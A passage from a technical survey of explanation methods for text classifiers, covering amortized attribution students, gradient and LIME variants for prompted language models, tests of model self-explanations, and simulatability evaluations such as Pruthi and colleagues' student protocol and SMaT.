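They ran the teacher on every training text and stored its scores with the classifier's label. The student, a small four-layer Transformer, learned to predict the scores from the text and the label. For a new text, the student needs only the classifier's label and one forward pass.

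L2E trains the student to predict rankings or categories instead of exact scores, because the scores can vary between runs of the same teacher. One version learns which token should rank higher in every pair of tokens in the text. The other sorts the scores into five labels: high negative, low negative, neutral, low positive and high positive. Positive scores are split into high and low at their average, and so are negative scores.

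Suppose the teacher scores the words in "This is a great movie" as 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.06. The positive scores average about 0.25, so "great" is labelled high positive, and "this", "a" and "movie" are labelled low positive. If another run gave "great" 0.8, its label would not change. The time needed to compare pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so Situ and colleagues recommend the labels for longer texts.

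They tested L2E with BERT on news topics and with two BERT variants, DistilBERT on SST film reviews and ALBERT on CoLA's grammatical judgements. For faithfulness, they gave the classifier only the words an explanation picked out and checked whether its prediction stayed the same. For stability, they compared each text's explanation with those of the three most similar texts in the test set and measured how far the highlighted words overlapped. The table gives results, as percentages, for two of the teachers, with the five-label version of the student.

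| Source of the explanation | Same prediction: News | SST | CoLA | Overlap: News | SST | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 43.6 | 45.8 | 70 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 19.3 |
| LIME | 99 | 84 | 71 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 17.5 |
| Student of LIME | 98 | 82 | 80 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 25.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 70 | 23 | 72 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| Student of Kernel SHAP | 90 | 70 | 72 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 21.8 |

The student was about as faithful as LIME and much more faithful than Kernel SHAP on two of the three tasks. The CoLA results are less informative because its sentences average only eight words and random selections did nearly as well as most explanations.

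The ranking version did less well. In a second test, Situ and colleagues masked the top-ranked words and measured how far the log-odds of the prediction fell. On news and SST, masking the student's words had less effect than masking the teacher's in 9 of 12 comparisons. With LIME as the teacher, the log-odds on SST fell by 5.01 for the teacher's words and 2.93 for the student's.

The student's greater stability helps if the teacher's variation was noise, but it is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the classifier. The student is given the text and the label but not the classifier's internal computations, so it may learn to highlight "great" wherever the word appears. If the classifier relies on "great" in one review and ignores it in a similar one, an explanation that treats both reviews the same way will be wrong about one of them.

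On 100 long film reviews, the student averaged 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.7 for gradient times input, 90 for LIME and 1,135 for Deep SHAP. It was about 600 times faster than LIME and 7,600 times faster than Deep SHAP, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75,000. These times exclude running the teacher on the training texts, which numbered 108,000 for the news dataset. If the teacher is slow, training a student saves time overall only when people want explanations for more texts than the student was trained on.

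### Training a classifier to need the rationale

Situ and colleagues also tried to establish which words a faithful explanation should highlight, using the film reviews in which Zaidan and colleagues had marked human rationales. They copied each training review, replaced the rationale with mask tokens, and labelled the copy "neutral". They then trained a classifier on the originals and the copies. If the classifier can no longer tell positive from negative without the rationale, it should be relying on the rationale, and a faithful explanation should highlight those words.

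The explanations scored poorly on this test. On positive reviews, LIME and its student both had an F1 of 17% against the rationales. On negative reviews, LIME had 21% and its student 20%. With occlusion as the teacher, the student highlighted 92% of the rationale words in positive reviews, up from the teacher's 42%, but only 10% of the words the student highlighted were in the rationale. These averages imply that the student highlighted roughly nine times as many words as the annotators had.

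A more basic weakness of the test is that only the neutral copies contain mask tokens, so the classifier could learn to predict "neutral" whenever one appears. It could then separate positive from negative reviews without using the rationale. Occlusion would be especially misleading for such a classifier because it replaces words with mask tokens, so any masked word could look important. A useful control would be to mask the same number of unmarked words in other copies and keep their original labels.

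### Noise and errors in the teacher's scores

Whether a student can be better than its teacher depends on what is wrong with the teacher. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, analysed students that learn by minimising the squared difference from the teacher's scores. If s is the student's score for a token and t is the teacher's, which varies from run to run, then

average of (s − t)² = (s − average of t)² + variance of t

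The student can reduce only the first term on the right, by predicting the teacher's average score. Random noise in the teacher's scores therefore cancels out with enough training data, but any systematic error remains. For example, in a long text with both "dull" and "boring", LIME's scores at the default kernel width settle at about 0.37 per word. A perfect student of LIME would learn that value, even though each word's Shapley value is ½.

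Experiments on images supported this analysis. Students trained on rough Kernel SHAP scores were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training scores had used about a tenth as many samples. When Covert and colleagues used a teacher with a known bias, the student did poorly. Students trained on noisy LIME scores improved on those scores but were harder to train, because the size of LIME's scores varied between inputs. The analysis does not cover L2E's rankings or five labels, since sorting noisy scores into labels can introduce a systematic error.

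Teacher noise is a serious problem for text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, changing only the random seed. With 200 samples per review, the token rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.16 and shared only about one of their top five tokens. With 8,000 samples the correlation rose to 0.63, but each explanation took two minutes.

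Yang and colleagues trained their student on a slower, more stable estimate of Shapley values, and it took less than 0.05 seconds per text. On Yelp, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the teacher's, compared with 0.51 for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples. On MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the student's correlation was only 0.42, compared with 0.60 for Kernel SHAP. When they masked the top-scoring tokens, the student was more faithful than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples or the teacher.

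The student removes some noise but adds errors of its own. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may miss important tokens that are rare in its training texts. A trained student also hides some of the randomness, because it always gives the same scores for the same text. When students were trained on identical data with different seeds, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.76 on Yelp.

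### Learning to select words as well as predict

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses a different teacher-student method, REKD, in which the teacher and the student each consist of two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of the tokens, which serve as the explanation. A predictor then classifies the text from those tokens alone, with the embeddings of the other tokens replaced by zeros.

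This is hard for small networks to learn. The selector needs a good predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs well-chosen words to learn the task. REKD therefore trains the student on four things: the true label, a target for the share of words selected, the teacher's probability of selecting each token, and the teacher's class probabilities. The first two make up 30% of the training objective, and the two teacher terms make up the other 70%. Early in training the selection probabilities are soft, so the student learns roughly which words the teacher is likely to select. The probabilities then gradually sharpen into yes-or-no choices.

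On IMDB reviews, with about 10% of tokens selected, the accuracies were:

| Model | Whole text | Selected words, no teacher | Selected words, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.2% to 91.4% across both settings | | |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The students even beat networks of the same size that read the whole text, but those networks had no teacher, so the gain may not have come from selecting words. In image experiments, copying only the teacher's selections gave nearly the full benefit, while copying only its predictions did worse than training without a teacher. Dai and Goebel did not report the equivalent comparison for text.

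REKD trains a new classifier with the explanation built in, so it is not a post-hoc method and can't explain an existing classifier's decisions. It guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected tokens. However, the selector processes the whole review and could learn to encode the answer in its selections, for example by selecting a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. The highlighted tokens would then be exactly what the predictor used, but they would not show what in the review led the selector to choose them. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and argue that copying a checked teacher's selections reduces it.

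## Applying the methods to large language models

Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. The prompt might be "Is this review negative? Answer yes or no", followed by the review, and the next token the model generates is the label. Gradient and surrogate methods still apply, with some adjustment.

A prompted model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including labels such as "yes" and "no", rather than one logit per class. If a label consists of several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

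The instructions are part of the input too, so they can receive scores. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the logit of "truthful" depended most on the word "deceive" in the instructions. Methods that delete words can fail on instructions, because without "Answer yes or no" the model may not produce a label. A simple solution is to keep the instructions unchanged and score only the words of the text being classified, but the scores then don't measure how much the wording of the instructions contributed.

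Companies often provide their models only through an interface that returns text, so users can't compute gradients. LIME normally records a probability, but a single run of such a model gives only a "yes" or a "no". Repeating each run many times gives an estimate of the probability but multiplies the cost.

Some models write out their reasoning before the label, and this reasoning becomes part of the input used to predict the label. A gradient from the label back to the text being classified treats the reasoning as fixed, so it misses the text's effect on the reasoning. Deleting a word and regenerating both the reasoning and the label includes this effect, but random variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the word.

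### Which logit to differentiate

The obvious quantity to explain is the logit of the label that the model generated. But probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so a token can raise the "yes" logit without making "yes" any more likely. Suppose two tokens in the prompt have these effects:

| Token | Effect on "yes" logit | Effect on "no" logit | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
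| "dull" | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| "Answer" | +4 | +4 | 0 |

An explanation of the "yes" logit would rank "Answer" above "dull", although "Answer" does not favour either label over the other. Differentiating the gap between the logits, z_yes − z_no, correctly ranks "dull" above "Answer".

The log-probability of "yes" also works. If "yes" and "no" together have nearly all the probability, the gradient of this log-probability is the gradient of the logit gap times 1 − p_yes, so the ranking is the same.

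*Jacobian Scopes* covers such choices with one formula. The model's last layer produces a list of numbers h, and each vocabulary token has a list of weights w, so that its logit is w · h. A prompt token's influence is the L2 norm of the gradient of v · h with respect to the token's embedding, for a chosen list v. Setting v to w_yes explains the "yes" logit, and setting it to w_yes − w_no explains the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. Each takes one backward pass. The influence has no sign, so finding which label a word supports requires gradient times input on the gap instead.

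One version, called Fisher Scope, sets v to the direction in which a small change in h most alters the model's whole probability distribution. It finds this direction from a matrix that, when only "yes" and "no" have any real probability, reduces to

p_yes × p_no × (w_yes − w_no)(w_yes − w_no)ᵀ

The direction is then w_yes − w_no, so for a yes-or-no classifier Fisher Scope amounts to explaining the gap.

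The researchers tested these scores on six language models with 1 to 4 billion weights, which predicted the last word of a story passage or of a translated sentence. They replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the resulting falls in the correct word's log-probability into one measure. Fisher Scope beat the single-logit version in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 0.01 to 0.14 on a measure that mostly lay between 1 and 2. This modestly supports explaining more than one logit, but the models were predicting words, not classifying text.

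### Baselines for generative models

*Jacobian Scopes* found that zeros can be a poor baseline for integrated gradients in these models. In one prompt, the plain gradient traced the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave far more weight to the earliest tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

To find the cause, the researchers plotted the gradients at points along the path. Near the baseline, every embedding is almost zero. Language models tend to give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of what they are, a pattern called an attention sink. On these near-zero inputs, the attention sink outweighed other effects, and a token's influence fell roughly exponentially with its position. The gradients were also large near the baseline, so this part of the path dominated the average. Further along, function words such as "and" often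 had the highest scores.

Normalisation may help explain the large gradients. Like LayerNorm in BERT, it largely cancels the scale of an embedding, so shrinking the embedding tenfold makes the gradient through the normalisation step ten times larger.

The plots cover a single prompt, and the damage varied between models in the word-prediction tests. On story passages, integrated gradients scored 0.69 with both Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, while gradient times input scored 1.12 and 1.56 respectively. The two methods scored almost the same on both Qwen2.5 models. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients beat every other method when the test replaced tokens with zeros, but not when it replaced them with padding. The researchers used only 20 points on the path, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. The results are a reason to check integrated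 gradients for a bias towards early tokens, but not to rule it out for all language models.

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs diffusion model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a more natural baseline, the [MASK] token. Its training replaced anywhere from a few to nearly all of the tokens with [MASK], so its training inputs included texts that were almost entirely masked. Models trained only to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing words.

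It is doubtful that training prepares the model for the whole path from [MASK] to the real token, as the paper claims, because training replaced whole tokens and never included an embedding halfway between [MASK] and "dull". Masking one token at a time and recording the fall in the logit, which is how the paper originally defines input attribution, avoids these in-between points. The paper's four interpretability measures concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't show whether the [MASK] baseline makes token scores more faithful. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked text could give it a similar baseline, but the scores would then explain the altered model rather than the original.

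### Reducing the number of features

LIME fits one coefficient per word, and prompts can be very long. A 25-word review needs 25 coefficients, while a 6,000-word contract needs 6,000. With 1,000 samples, LIME has 40 samples per coefficient for the review but only one for every six coefficients for the contract, which is far too few. Sampling the contract also takes a lot of computation because, if LIME deletes half the words on average, the model has to process about 3 million words for one explanation.

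Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a cheaper model, the proxy, to find the part of the document worth examining:

1. Split the document into paragraphs, run LIME on the proxy with paragraphs as the features, and keep the top-scoring ones.
2. Split those into sentences and repeat, until the remaining text is short enough.
3. Run LIME on the target model, deleting words only within the remaining text. Each of those words has a 50% chance of staying in a sample, and the rest of the document never changes.

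For a question about which state's law governs a contract, this picked out "Governing", "Law" and "Illinois".

Liu and colleagues tested Focus-LIME on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The score was the average fall in the answer's probability as they deleted the top 1 to 100 words. On contracts with GPT-4o as the target, Focus-LIME scored 0.481. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples scored 0, and so did LIME run entirely on the proxy with 10,000 samples. When GPT-4o did the narrowing instead of the proxy, the score was 0.489, so the gain comes from narrowing and the proxy mainly saves money. They did not compare Focus-LIME with LIME on whole sentences, which would have been a stronger baseline than LIME on thousands of words.

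They also tried narrowing on IMDb reviews, which averaged 228 words. Fixing the least important words one by one improved the deletion score by 11.4% on average. However, for each review they chose the stopping point with the best deletion score, so the result could not be worse than ordinary LIME's. Some of the improvement may be due to this selection.

Keeping the rest of the document fixed can hide evidence. Suppose the input to the two-word classifier is a long review with "dull" in the selected passage and "boring" outside it. Every sample then contains "boring", so the output is always 1 and "dull" scores 0. The same could happen when two clauses of a contract support the same answer. If the proxy discards a passage that the target model relied on, the final step cannot recover it.

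Another option is to score whole sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, 2026) used prompts that averaged about 15 sentences, so LIME would need only about 15 coefficients per prompt. They still allowed LIME 1,000 model calls per prompt, and trained a network to avoid repeating those calls for each new prompt.

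The method first trains a surrogate on the target model's prompts and responses. The surrogate learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones and scores how well a prompt and a response fit together. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen response sentence well and leave out those that fit it badly. Training takes 20,000 calls to the target model, the same number LIME uses to explain 20 prompts, and explanations after that need no calls.

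Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections by having models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran the model again with only the selected facts, and again with those facts removed, and measured how strongly each new text still implied the original sentence. A good selection produces a large difference between the two measurements. The interpreter scored 0.108 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.228 with Gemma-2-9B. Sentence-level LIME using only generated text did slightly better, at 0.131 and 0.250, so the interpreter's advantage is that it needs less computation. Random selections scored below zero.

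The interpreter learns which sentences usually go together, which may differ from what a particular response depended on. It also matched against full response sentences, and a one-word label would provide much less information. Sentence scores are too coarse to expose some shortcuts. For "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", they would highlight the whole sentence whether the classifier used "horror" or "lacks cohesion".

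### Asking the model for the decisive words

A language model can also be asked to list the words that decided its answer. This requires no access to the weights, and the model can return the list in the same call as the label. But the model generates the list in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the list matches the computation behind the label.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared self-reports with post-hoc methods. Across ten datasets, they asked three language models whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera. The models had to answer yes or no and give a score for each word or field. The post-hoc methods were LEMON, which adapts LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer flips and counts how often each field was involved. To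 test faithfulness, the researchers masked the highest-scoring features and measured how much the model's performance fell.

When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, the self-reports were often inconsistent and only weakly faithful. The post-hoc methods, LEMON and CERTA, were significantly more trustworthy but needed far more computation. The test somewhat favours these methods because they, like the test, change the input and observe the answer. The researchers then combined the two approaches in a method called Ellmer, which uses the top features from three differently worded self-reports to guide which changes to test. Its quality was comparable to that of the post-hoc methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

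In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) judged self-reports more favourably. They asked four open models to classify film reviews, news articles on forced labour and claims about climate change, and to name the words that justified each answer. The named words were faithful by their test, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they compared self-reports with different kinds of attribution. Brandl and Eberle also measured faithfulness only for correct predictions, where the words that justify the true label are more likely to be the ones the model used. A prompted model may also depend on formatting tokens, so high scores for them are not necessarily mistakes.

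Rezaee and colleagues included self-reports in their biography test, with two further measures of how much of the original sentence survived: its similarity to the new text and its log-likelihood. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Llama: implied | Llama: similarity | Llama: likelihood | Gemma: implied | Gemma: similarity | Gemma: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
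| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |

Gemma's self-report was the best of the three methods on the first measure and the worst on the other two. Llama's was the worst on all three measures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.120 on the first measure when explaining Llama's output, better than Llama itself, which suggests that Llama had no special insight into its own behaviour. The methods could select different numbers of sentences, and selecting more tends to widen the difference being measured, so some of the gaps between methods may be due to how many sentences each selected.

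*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which remove words, are unsuitable for self-reports. One reason is that the same model can give different labels and different explanations for the same input. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can lower accuracy. Asking only after the model has given its label keeps the label unchanged but requires a second call.

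Researchers have also tried training models to give better self-reports. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to name the word that an attribution method scored highest. The model becomes a student of the attribution method, so it can also learn that method's systematic errors.

### Access and cost

Gradient scores take less computation than other attributions when the weights are available. *Jacobian Scopes* reports 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on one graphics card. In the table, "label probability" means that the interface must return the label's probability or the user must estimate it from repeated runs.

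| Method | Access to the model | Model calls per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Fisher Scope | weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point, usually 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion | label probability | 1 per word, plus 1 for the full text |
| LIME on words | label probability | 1 per sample, 5,000 by default |
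| Focus-LIME | label probability, plus a proxy model | 1 per sample, plus the proxy's own runs |
| Sentence-level LIME | text only | up to 1,000 |
| Trained sentence interpreter | text only | none, after 20,000 for training |
| Self-report | text only | none beyond the label's own call, or 1 if asked afterwards |
| Ellmer | text only | 3 self-reports, plus a reduced number of tests |

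## Testing an explanation by what a student learns from it

None of the attributions so far can be checked against a known correct answer, but a classifier's predictions are easy to record. If an explanation conveys how the classifier works, it should make those predictions easier to anticipate. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues turned this idea into a test that needs no marked evidence. The test dates from 2020, and the final version appeared in a journal in April 2022.

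They compare it to predicting a graduate admissions committee's decisions. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee had also given a useful reason for each decision, the applicant should predict new decisions better. A form letter about the large number of applications would not help.

### The protocol

The classifier is the teacher, and the test compares two students:

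1. Run the teacher on a set of texts and record its labels, including the wrong ones. The student never sees the true labels.
2. Train one student on the texts and the teacher's labels.
3. Train a second student on the same texts and labels, plus an explanation of each prediction.
4. Give both students new texts without explanations, and count how often each predicts the teacher's label.

The share of matches is the simulation accuracy. With f_T for the teacher, f_S for the student and x for an unseen text, it is

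A(f_S, f_T) = average over x of [1 if f_S(x) = f_T(x), otherwise 0]

The value of the explanations is the second student's simulation accuracy minus the first student's. Simulation accuracy is calculated in the same way as the fidelity of a readable student, but the student here doesn't have to be readable because it is used only to measure the explanations.

An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would let a student simulate the teacher perfectly, but no person could use it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore restricted explanations to highlighted words. In the main experiments, every method highlighted its top-scoring 10% of tokens, so that none could gain an advantage by highlighting more. The researchers also used some students whose architecture differed from the teacher's, so these students could not have copied its weights.

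### Label leakage

Step 4 leaves out the explanations because they can give away the label. Pruthi and colleagues illustrate this with a "trivial" explanation that highlights the first 10% of a review's tokens if the teacher predicts positive and the next 10% if it predicts negative. A student that sees the highlights at test time can check whether the first token is highlighted and score 100% without reading the review.

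Ordinary explanations can also leak the teacher's prediction. Suppose a review praises the cast but calls the plot dull. If the explanation highlights only "dull", the student can guess that the teacher predicted negative, but this may not help it guess the teacher's prediction for the next review.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept explanations at test time and tried to correct for leakage. They studied explanations written as sentences, which often give away the answer. By their estimate, human-written explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Their method sorts the examples into two groups, according to whether the student can predict the label from the explanation alone. Within each group it computes the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the text, and then it averages the two gains:

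LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking examples + gain among non-leaking examples)

Pruthi and colleagues object that this score still fails on the trivial explanation. If every explanation leaks, the second group is empty and the score is undefined. If 999 out of 1,000 leak, the one remaining text determines half of the score. For example, suppose the trivial highlights raise the student's accuracy from 70% to 100% on the leaking texts, and the student happens to go from wrong to right on the remaining one. The score is then ½ × (0.3 + 1) = 0.65, although the explanations convey nothing about how the teacher works.

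The disagreement continues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which trains a student that receives highlights at test time, on the grounds that words from the input add no information. The trivial explanation is a counterexample, because the choice of which words to highlight is itself information.

### Two ways to learn from highlights

The protocol leaves open how a student should use the highlights during training. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways.

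Attention regularization adds a penalty when the student's attention differs from the highlights:

loss = error on the teacher's labels + λ × KL(highlights ‖ student's attention)

The target spreads the attention evenly over the highlighted tokens and gives almost none to the rest. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's attention is from that target. If two tokens are highlighted and each gets 0.1 of the student's attention, the divergence is about log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. If each gets 0.4, it falls to 0.22. For BERT students, the penalty applies to the last layer's attention from the start-of-text marker, averaged over that layer's attention heads (its parallel attention calculations).

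Multitask learning gives the student a second task, which is to predict the highlights themselves:

loss = −log p(teacher's label) − log p(highlights)

Both tasks share most of the student's weights, so learning which words the explainer marks can change how the student represents the text. This works for students without attention.

Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students could learn from good highlights. They used the human rationales of Zaidan and colleagues, with human labels in place of a teacher's. With 600 reviews, attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning did not help until there were 900 reviews. Accuracy fell steadily as they randomly removed more of the human highlights (the correlation between accuracy and the amount removed was −0.72).

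### Results on film reviews

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier of IMDb reviews with 93.5% accuracy. The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for some methods and students. Layer conductance is a method related to integrated gradients that scores units inside the network, here those in the first layer.

| Highlights used in training | BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 reviews | LSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 reviews | LSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 reviews |
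|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient times input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

In the first column, attention helped most, with a gain of 2.4 points that meant 28% fewer disagreements between student and teacher. Integrated gradients came second, and LIME made no useful difference. Trivial highlights lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, probably because they directed the student to the opening words whether or not those words mattered.

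With 4,000 reviews, trivial highlights improved the LSTM student by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME's highlights did. This contradicts Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that trivial explanations do not beat training without explanations. The trivial highlights probably helped because predicting them amounts to predicting the label again, which gives a weak student extra training. Even random highlights added 4.7 points, so for this student they are a fairer baseline than no highlights. Integrated gradients beat random highlights by 3.0 points, attention by 2.3 and LIME by 1.3.

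The ranking of methods was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed, averaged 0.52 across all pairs of student types and training methods. It was 0.95 when only the settings of one LSTM student changed.

LIME may have done badly partly because Pruthi and colleagues used so few samples. They drew only twice as many as a review had tokens, or about 460 for an average IMDb review, which is less than a tenth of the official package's default. The results are therefore weak evidence against LIME at its default settings.

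LIME nevertheless came first when Pruthi and colleagues scored the same explanations by deleting words:

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Attention | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.29 |

They say LIME led in the deletion tests because those tests, like LIME, run the teacher on texts with missing words. The rankings from the deletion tests and the student tests agreed only moderately, with an average τ of 0.39.

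### Whether the test favours attention

Attention regularization trains the student's attention to match the highlights, so it seems likely to favour highlights taken from the teacher's attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention explanations also did well in multitask learning, including with the LSTM that has no attention.

With an LSTM student, attention explanations still helped but lost their clear lead. They came third with 4,000 reviews and led by 0.9 points with 8,000. The result was similar for an LSTM with an attention layer. Trained with attention regularization on 2,000 reviews, it reached 84.6% with attention explanations and 85.5% with either integrated gradients or layer conductance. Attention explanations were consistently well ahead only when the student was a BERT model like the teacher, and in that case they led under both ways of training. The advantage may therefore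 come less from attention regularization than from the similarity between teacher and student, since a BERT student can more easily reproduce what another BERT model's attention picks out.

### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test on 30 crowd workers in three groups. Each worker read 40 film reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlights, then guessed what the teacher had predicted for 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher was wrong on half of the reviews, so a worker who always gave the true sentiment would score about 50%.

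The average simulation accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention and 0.87 for LIME against attention). Workers within each group varied so much that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The trial provides no evidence that LIME or attention helped people, and it had no comparison group without highlights.

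An earlier study had a stronger design. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. In one of their two tests, the students:

1. studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions but no explanations;
2. predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs;
3. studied the original 16 examples again, now with explanations;
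4. predicted its output on the same new inputs again.

Each person therefore served as their own baseline. In the other test, people saw an explanation for one input and predicted the classifier's output for an edited version of that input. In both tests, Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs by whether the classifier was right, so people could not score well by guessing the true label.

When Hase and Bansal pooled both tests, LIME raised accuracy on film reviews by 0.99 percentage points from a baseline of about 63% (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +11 points, so a useful gain remains possible. On tables of personal data, used to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points (p = 0.014). None of the other four methods had a significant effect in either domain in these pooled results.

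People may find it harder to learn from explanations that highlight words than from those that highlight table columns. A column such as education appears in every income prediction, while the words highlighted in one review may never appear in the next. People also already know how to judge a review, which can interfere with learning how a faulty classifier judges it. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped on the edited inputs, so collecting ratings doesn't solve the problem.

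### Training the explainer to teach

Student performance can serve as a target for improving explanations as well as a measure of them. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way in Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), which trains only the explainer and the student and leaves the teacher unchanged.

The explainer combines the teacher's attention heads. For IMDb, the teacher was a small version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, with 48 heads. Each head h gives every token a raw attention score, s_h. The explainer learns a weight λ_h for each head and computes

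explanation = softmax(Σ λ_h s_h)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the method sets many of them to exactly 0. Training alternates between two loops:

- The inner loop updates the student to match the teacher's labels and, through its own attention, the current explanations.
- The outer loop tests the student on other texts without explanations. It calculates how the student's errors would have changed if the explanations had been slightly different, and adjusts the head weights accordingly.

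The outer loop calculates how a change in the head weights would affect the student's next update, and how that update would affect the student's errors. Doing this through a full training run would take too much computation, so SMaT does it for only one update. It makes a trial update to the student, uses the result to adjust the explainer, and then discards the trial update.

On IMDb, the median simulation accuracy of five students was:

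| Explanations | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient times input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

With 500 reviews, SMaT added almost 10 points, and its students did about as well as the best of the other students did with 2,000. The comparison somewhat favors SMaT, because its explainer also learned from the outer loop's texts. But the explainer learned only 48 weights, too few to carry much information about individual reviews.

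The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, where SMaT improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points over training without explanations. In the third task, the teacher rated the quality of machine translations, and SMaT raised the correlation between the student's and teacher's ratings from 0.77 to 0.86 with 4,200 examples. With 8,400 examples, students that learned from plain gradient norms did slightly better than those that learned from SMaT.

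Integrated gradients helped the students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments but lowered accuracy with 1,000 or 2,000 reviews in those of Fernandes and colleagues, who suggest that the format of the explanations may be responsible. They passed all the scores through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1, instead of selecting the top 10% of tokens. When scores are small, as they tend to be for long reviews, softmax gives nearly equal weights to every token. For example, scores of 0.3 and 0.1 become weights in a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Fernandes and colleagues also used 10 points on the path for integrated gradients, compared with 50 in the earlier work. The test result therefore depends on both the explanation method and how its scores are given to the student.

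### Whether teaching value is faithfulness

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes this kind of test as a special case of testing faithfulness, in which a person or a language model predicts the model's behavior. But a student can learn a lot from an unfaithful explanation and nothing from a faithful one.

A student of the two-word classifier would soon learn from labels alone that "dull" or "boring" means negative. After that, even perfectly correct highlights would not improve its accuracy.

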